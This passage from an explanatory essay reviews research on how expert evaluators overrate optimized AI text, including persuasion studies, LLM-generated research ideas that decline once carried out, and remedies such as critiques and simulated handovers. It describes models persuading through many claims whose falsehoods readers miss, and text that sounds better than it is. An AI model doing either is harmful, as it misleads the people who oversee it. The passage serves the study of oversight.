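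These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, and a doctor reading notes in a familiar specialty should do better. The results are most relevant when panel members are at the limits of their expertise, such as when a surgeon has to judge a summary's account of a rare psychiatric drug.

### Persuasive text and deceptive text

Extra reading time may also expose evaluators to more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The experts in the study tried to persuade ordinary online participants, so it did not test how easily experts themselves are persuaded.

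In the political experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat about something else, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human reply length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

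The amount of information seems to explain much of the advantage. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

However, ten true facts can change someone's mind without misleading them, and a policy position has no answer key to show whether the change was a mistake. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, which is not the purpose of a hospital summary. The experiment therefore doesn't show that optimized text leads expert panels to false conclusions. It does give a reason to worry about text that makes more claims than a reader can check, because false claims may persuade as much as true ones.

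Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to help a hospital that adopts a prompt on the day its panel votes. The hospital would be better protected if it gave both prompts the same word limit and had the doctors check a random sample of claims against the notes before forming an overall impression.

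### Quality that appears only in use

A reader can understand a research idea completely and still not know whether it will work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 language-technology researchers for ideas about new ways to prompt language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers'.

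A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas were any good by having researchers carry them out. It randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers; 19 of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change experimental details, such as which dataset to use, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after execution. The effectiveness score before execution was a prediction.

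| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after | Extra loss for the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores also fell significantly more on all four. Afterwards, the human ideas had the higher average on every measure, though none of these differences was significant when the researchers counted each idea once. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the human lead significant on every measure in the table except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The model's apparent lead therefore disappeared after execution,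 but the experiment does not establish whether the human ideas were better.

The first reviewers had no results to read, so many of them scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had. They also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had not thought of when reading the proposals. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

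Changes to the experiments explain a small part of the drop. One of the model's ideas excited a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas lost a planned human evaluation this way, while none of the human ideas did. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

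### How far the ideas were optimized

The model's ideas came from a mild form of optimization. For each topic, Claude wrote 4,000 short ideas, and about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Claude then compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds, with a point for each win, and the highest scorers went to the reviewers. In an earlier test on pairs of conference submissions, Claude picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time.

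An LLM judge chose these ideas by best-of-n selection, which could favour ideas that only looked good. If they also looked good to the reviewers, the reviewers' scores would be too high as well. But nobody revised the ideas in response to the judge's scores, so the judge's errors could not build up over successive revisions. One of the researchers also picked a second set from the same pool by hand.

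Measuring how much the selection mattered would require carrying out some of the ideas that the judge ranked low. If those lost just as much, the likely cause would be that the model writes proposals that sound better than they are, with or without selection. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that experts can overrate a model's text, but only suggestive evidence that optimization makes them do so.

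### Predictions that more experts do not improve

Experts have also done badly at predicting results directly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers predicted which idea had worked better in each of 45 pairs from their own fields. The majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a similar failure in web design. Fifteen experts looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had won a real test with users. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Yet they agreed fairly well (average kappa 0.53). Their judgments were so similar that the 15 experts counted as only about 1.8 independent ones. They seem to have learned the same rules of thumb, which did not predict what users would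 do.

Both samples are small, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be as high as about 60%. Even that would be a poor basis for a final decision, and adding experts with the same training would hardly improve accuracy.

Looking up earlier work doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't show how a new idea will turn out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to other papers did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have worked better, but a preference based on the text can't establish that.

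### What helps a panel see more

The easiest remedy is to let evaluators say that they can't tell. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, an LLM judge answered only the half of cases where its confidence was highest, and its agreement with the real outcomes was a kappa of 0.31. The plausible range is 0.03 to 0.56, so the benefit may be small. A doctor who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will sometimes guess, and the hospital will count the guess as a judgment. With a third option, "I can't tell from this", the hospital could see which summaries need another kind of check.

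Planted errors can be used to measure how much a panel misses, though they don't improve its judgment. Krishna's team used them to choose careful readers, and a hospital can also use them to estimate how many real errors remain. A panel that catches 30 of 40 planted omissions misses about a quarter of them. If it also finds six real omissions, there were probably about eight in total, though the true number will be higher if real omissions are harder to notice than planted ones. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides ready-made datasets of annotated errors for testing whether checkers can detect flawed reasoning. A hospital would still need examples from its own summaries, and planted errors can't measure how well doctors foresee the results of a treatment.

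AI-written critiques have more direct support. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. Finding more flaws may not lead to better verdicts, because a critic can also raise false alarms. Kenton's experiments showed that a critic can also mislead a judge if its criticisms are too long.

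Recchia's first experiment on confirmation bias suggests that critiques are most useful when the model's first answer is wrong. In the experiment, 192 people discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions that GPT-3.5 had initially got wrong. This result is exploratory and needs repeating, but it is encouraging because a final check matters most when the model is wrong.

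General advice did less well. GPT-4 gave research suggestions to half of the freelancers, but these did not improve their accuracy, and in the first wave those who received them did slightly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. A critic for the hospital should therefore make specific objections that a doctor can check in a minute, such as "the notes record a penicillin reaction on day two, but the summary omits it".

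### Testing what the text leads people to do

None of these remedies can reveal a fault that appears only when someone acts on the text. Si's follow-up study tested ideas by carrying them out. It still needed 58 expert reviewers to score the finished projects, but they had results to judge, while the first reviewers had only proposals. Carrying out the 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours and cost roughly $114,000 in pay, while a review of a written idea cost $25. Few developers can afford to test every candidate this way, so it makes sense to test only the finalists.

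A hospital can start with a simulated handover. One doctor receives only the summary of a past patient's stay and writes the orders for the next day. A second doctor, who has the full notes, marks any order that could harm the patient. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the first doctor may prescribe penicillin, and the second doctor would mark that order, revealing the omission. The hospital can compare the two prompts by counting the marked orders each leads to, without putting anyone at risk.

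This test can detect a summary that misleads its reader, but not a plan that looks sensible to both doctors and then fails. Past records can't show whether the new prompt leads to better outcomes, because they don't show how the same patients would have fared with a different summary. The hospital would need a trial in which it randomly assigns new patients to the old or new prompt, keeps the full notes available to their doctors, and records the patients' outcomes.

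Such a trial has to be large, because serious harm is rare and patients get worse for many reasons unrelated to a summary. If 2% of patients suffered a medication error with the old prompt and 1% with the new one, the hospital would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should run the simulation first, and begin the trial only if the new prompt leads to no more harmful orders in the simulation than the old one.
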